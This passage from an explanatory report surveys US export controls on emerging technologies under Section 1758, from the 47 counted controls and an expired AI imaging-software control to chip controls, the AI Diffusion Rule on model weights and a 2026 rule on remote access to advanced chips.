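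Congress has considered going further. According to Mayer Brown, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both houses in September 2025, would deny universities federal money for fundamental research with certain organisations, including any Chinese university that supports China's defence capabilities. Another proposal would have required universities to track researchers who had worked on export-controlled subjects for the Pentagon, even after they left their jobs, and report any later work with designated foreign organisations. Congress left it out of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

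A university could comply with every condition in section 734.8 and still lose federal money under such a law. NSDD-189 would not prevent this, because it allows restrictions that Congress enacts. Such a funding ban would change little for the Chinese student in the first drone project unless the group also worked with one of the named organisations.

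## What did BIS end up controlling?

By December 2026, BIS had counted 47 controls under Section 1758, and only one dealt specifically with AI. It covered a narrow kind of software for analysing satellite and aerial images, and it expired in January 2023. BIS restricted AI far more through controls on chips, which it adopted under other parts of the Export Control Reform Act.

### The 47 controls

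The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page lists 46 multilateral controls and one unilateral control. Of the 46, 15 came through the Wassenaar Arrangement and 31 through the Australia Group.

| Date | Agreed in | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Wassenaar | 5 | Microwave transistors, post-quantum cryptography, deep-sea acoustic systems, software for recovering from an electromagnetic pulse, space launch vehicles and spacecraft |
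| January 2020 | No body | 1 | Software for analysing geospatial imagery |
| June 2020 | Australia Group | 25 | 24 precursor chemicals, single-use chambers for growing biological cultures |
| October 2020 | Wassenaar | 6 | Phone and computer forensic tools, police monitoring software, software for chip lithography masks, wafer-polishing know-how, certain machine tools, sub-orbital craft |
| October 2021 | Australia Group | 1 | Software for DNA and RNA synthesizers |
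| August 2022 | Wassenaar | 4 | Two semiconductor materials, chip design software, know-how for a type of engine combustion |
| January 2023 | Australia Group | 4 | Marine toxins |
| December 2024 | Australia Group | 1 | Automated peptide synthesizers |

The total depends heavily on how BIS counts controls. According to Gonzalez and Koren, a control can be a new ECCN, a new subparagraph or a change to an existing entry. The 24 precursor chemicals make up half the total, though they are all in one paragraph of the control list.

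Of the 47, 39 are listed as goods, six as software and only two as "technology" in the EAR sense. Those two are know-how for polishing silicon wafers to a very high flatness and for pressure gain combustion, which engineers are developing for gas turbine engines. The count of two understates how much know-how BIS controls, because other entries often cover the technology for a listed product.

In December 2021, Wassenaar members agreed to control the four items that BIS controlled in August 2022. BIS decided that the items met the criteria of Section 1758 and published their controls ahead of the other changes from that meeting, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. The Section 1758 designation helped BIS put these already agreed controls into force sooner.

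BIS chairs an interagency committee that assesses new candidates. Gonzalez and Koren illustrate the process with peptide synthesizers, machines that build short chains of amino acids, some of which are toxins. Many peptides were available only through biological production, and direct synthesis could become a simpler and more reliable route. BIS already controlled toxins and the related know-how, but not the machines. The arguments against a control were that several dozen small peptides were sold as medicines and that British and Swedish firms also made the equipment. Foreign supply would have ruled out a control under the joint letter's definition, but the officials took it as a reason to work with other governments. The resulting entry covers partly or fully automated machines that can make at least one millimole of a peptide.

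### The AI control that expired

The geospatial software control took effect on 6 January 2020, the day BIS published it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the software received a temporary code, ECCN 0D521. The entry applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of network widely used for recognising images. The software also had to do all of the following:

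1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, in images or in "point clouds" that map a surface, so as to collect examples with and without the object;
2. adjust the positive examples to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on the examples to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

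An analyst could mark some aircraft in satellite photographs and have such a program search for others, whichever way they pointed. The entry did not cover programs that lacked a graphical interface or did not adjust for rotation. It would therefore not have covered many research groups' own scripts or general machine-learning tools not designed for this purpose.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS reviewed applications case by case and allowed only one licence exception, for exports to US government agencies. Under the deemed export rule, a company would also have needed a licence to show unpublished source code to most foreign employees in the United States.

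BIS adopted the control through a 2012 procedure for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. It did not mention Section 1758 in the rule, though it later counted the control under that section. A classification under this procedure lasts a year unless BIS extends it, and the government must propose a multilateral control. BIS extended this one to January 2022 (Thompson Hine, *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2021) and then for another year.

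The United States took its proposal to Wassenaar, where all members must agree, and "did not obtain consensus", in BIS's words. The control expired in January 2023, and under the 2020 rule the software became EAR99, which usually needs no licence. BIS had described a piece of AI software precisely enough to control it, but because the control was unilateral, foreign developers could still sell similar programs.

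### The end of "emerging" and "foundational"

BIS stopped trying to separate emerging from foundational technologies in May 2022. It announced the change in a proposed rule on four marine toxins, and from then on called both "Section 1758 technologies". The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*, reports that BIS made the change because deciding which category a technology belonged to had sometimes delayed controls. BIS also pointed out that the act doesn't require it to define the terms or treat the categories differently.

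BIS used the toxins as its example. It suggested that an emerging technology is still in development, while a foundational one improves on something already in production. The toxins occur in nature, so in one sense they already exist. But making weapons from them would require new methods to isolate and purify them, so they also looked emerging.

BIS was under pressure to move faster. In June 2021, a congressional commission on China had accused it of failing to meet its responsibilities under the act, and by May 2022 it had not identified a single foundational technology. Representative McCaul still opposed the change because he feared that foundational technologies would now escape control. He recalled that Congress had given up a plan to screen American joint ventures abroad in exchange for a law that required Commerce to identify both emerging and foundational technologies.

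The counts provide little evidence that the change sped up new controls. BIS added 38 controls in the three years before the announcement and nine in the four and a half years after it. Even without the 24 chemicals, BIS added 14 in the earlier period.

### The chip controls of October 2022

BIS took its most important step on AI in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added ECCN 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China, and BIS would refuse most applications. The agency argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design weapons and monitor its citizens.

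Besides American exports, the controls covered many chips that foreign factories made with American technology or equipment. BIS also required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they did not know who would use the chips.

BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act as a whole for its authority. In the part on chipmaking equipment, it explained that it would not publish a Section 1758 rule, because the need was urgent and that section would include a notice and comment period. Urgency does not fully explain the choice, since BIS had also put the geospatial software control, which it counts under Section 1758, into force before taking comments. By relying on its general powers, BIS could act without first completing the review that Section 1758 requires, which covers a control's effect on American research, among other things.

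The new licence requirement for advanced chips and computers did not apply to deemed exports, so it added no barrier to sharing know-how for these chips with a Chinese student in an American laboratory, although older controls could still apply. A separate, weaker control on less powerful chips could require deemed export licences for nationals of a few countries such as Iran, but BIS let people keep the access they already had.

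In 2019, CSET's director predicted that controls on chips would push other countries to make their own, and found controls on chipmaking equipment more promising. BIS adopted both kinds of control together. In 2023 it also controlled newer etching machines. According to Gonzalez and Koren, the most precise of these were available only from Wassenaar countries.

In January 2026, BIS loosened part of the chip policy and began considering exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents case by case (Federal Register, 2026). Under the rule, exporters must show that American customers will not face delays, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. BIS again relied on its general powers under Sections 1753 and 1754 of the act.

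### Quantum and semiconductor items

In September 2024 BIS adopted further controls more closely connected to university research. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added 18 ECCNs, covering quantum computers and their components, advanced chip production and metal 3D printers. It also deleted an older entry for neural network chips because 3A090 now covered chips for AI.

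Several partner countries had adopted matching controls, though Wassenaar had not. Exports need a licence worldwide, with an exception for countries that have equivalent controls on the same items. BIS referred to Section 1758 only for the government's duty to seek multilateral agreement, and it left all these items out of its tally without saying why. They may not have fit either of the two headings on its page, because partner governments support the controls but no multilateral body has adopted them. That explanation is uncertain, since BIS described part of the new control as unilateral. Alternatively, the agencies may never have formally identified the items under Section 1758. The omission matters little for foreign investment reviews, because the law on "critical technologies" also covers items that BIS controls for regional stability, including these.

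The deemed export terms varied by field:

- For certain etching equipment, BIS required no deemed export licences at all under the new controls.
- For most other software and know-how, it required them only for people from China and other countries of concern. Employees and contractors who already had access could generally keep it.
- For know-how about gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the most advanced chips, existing staff from those countries could continue under a general licence, which is a standing permission. Their employers had to report to BIS every year.
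- For quantum technology, a similar general licence covered people from those countries whether or not they already had jobs in the field.

BIS said it set the quantum terms because experts were scarce. More than half of American degrees in quantum fields went to temporary residents, and BIS thought requiring individual licences would be "devastating" to progress. Institutions still had to send BIS annual reports with much the same information as a licence application, and notify it within 30 days when a covered person left. BIS could then require a licence for an individual if it had concerns about that person's access.

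BIS said it lacked comparable information on 3D printing, and it imposed the licence requirement there without a general licence. A Chinese engineer newly hired to work on the controlled printers' confidential designs would therefore need a licence, while one hired to work on controlled quantum designs would not. BIS also asked whether it should withdraw the general licence for quantum items, and whether the items arose in basic research that scientists intended to publish. The fundamental research exclusion still covered work that met its conditions.

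### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS controlled AI models themselves for the first time in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule extended licence requirements for advanced chips to many more countries and created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. The weights were "technology" under the EAR, unlike most items in the Section 1758 tally.

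The control initially applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It exempted models whose developers had made the weights widely available, and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even above the threshold. The threshold could "float upwards" as developers published better models, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. For example, if a company trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, its weights would need a licence for many destinations until someone released a more powerful open-weight model.

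This treatment of open models followed the EAR's general approach to published information. A company might need a licence to send private weights to one partner abroad, even though a university could publish equally powerful weights for anyone to download. The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States with chips that depended on American technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use a licence exception for many exports, but not for exports to countries under a US arms embargo.

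Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

GAO examined that announcement a year later at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress may then overturn it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the announcement was itself such a rule because it suspended legal requirements for everyone subject to them. The planned repeal was not yet final, so the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

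Exporters still faced requirements that BIS had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against the rule because the government has five years to bring a case. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February under the new title "AI Action Plan Implementation". The formal repeal came only in November.

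### Remote access to chips

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and restricted the use of advanced chips over the internet. Chinese companies could previously rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing the chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

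BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). That equals about 570 chips at the 21,000-unit ceiling for the H200 class. Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one. A data centre already above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue the service. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

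BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS removed the entry for model weights, but kept the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made chips and its licence exception for chip manufacturing.

Following a presidential order, BIS writes "super intelligence (SI)" in these documents where it earlier wrote "artificial intelligence", but the new name did not extend the controls to more kinds of AI. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Without 4E091, BIS had no entry specifically for model weights, and its main AI controls again covered chips, the computers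 that contain them, and related software and know-how.

### A pending Section 1758 rule

BIS may still add to its tally. On 4 June 2026 the White House received an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls" for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The government's published agenda describes the rule only as making changes based on Section 1758 technology controls. BIS had apparently not published it by early December, and the newest control in the tally was still the December 2024 control on peptide synthesizers.

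It is unclear whether the pending rule covers AI. Gonzalez and Koren named advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum and space as ETTAC's subjects for 2025. The 14 critical and emerging fields in a White House strategy of August 2026 do include "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy", but that list, like the 2018 notice, imposes no controls.
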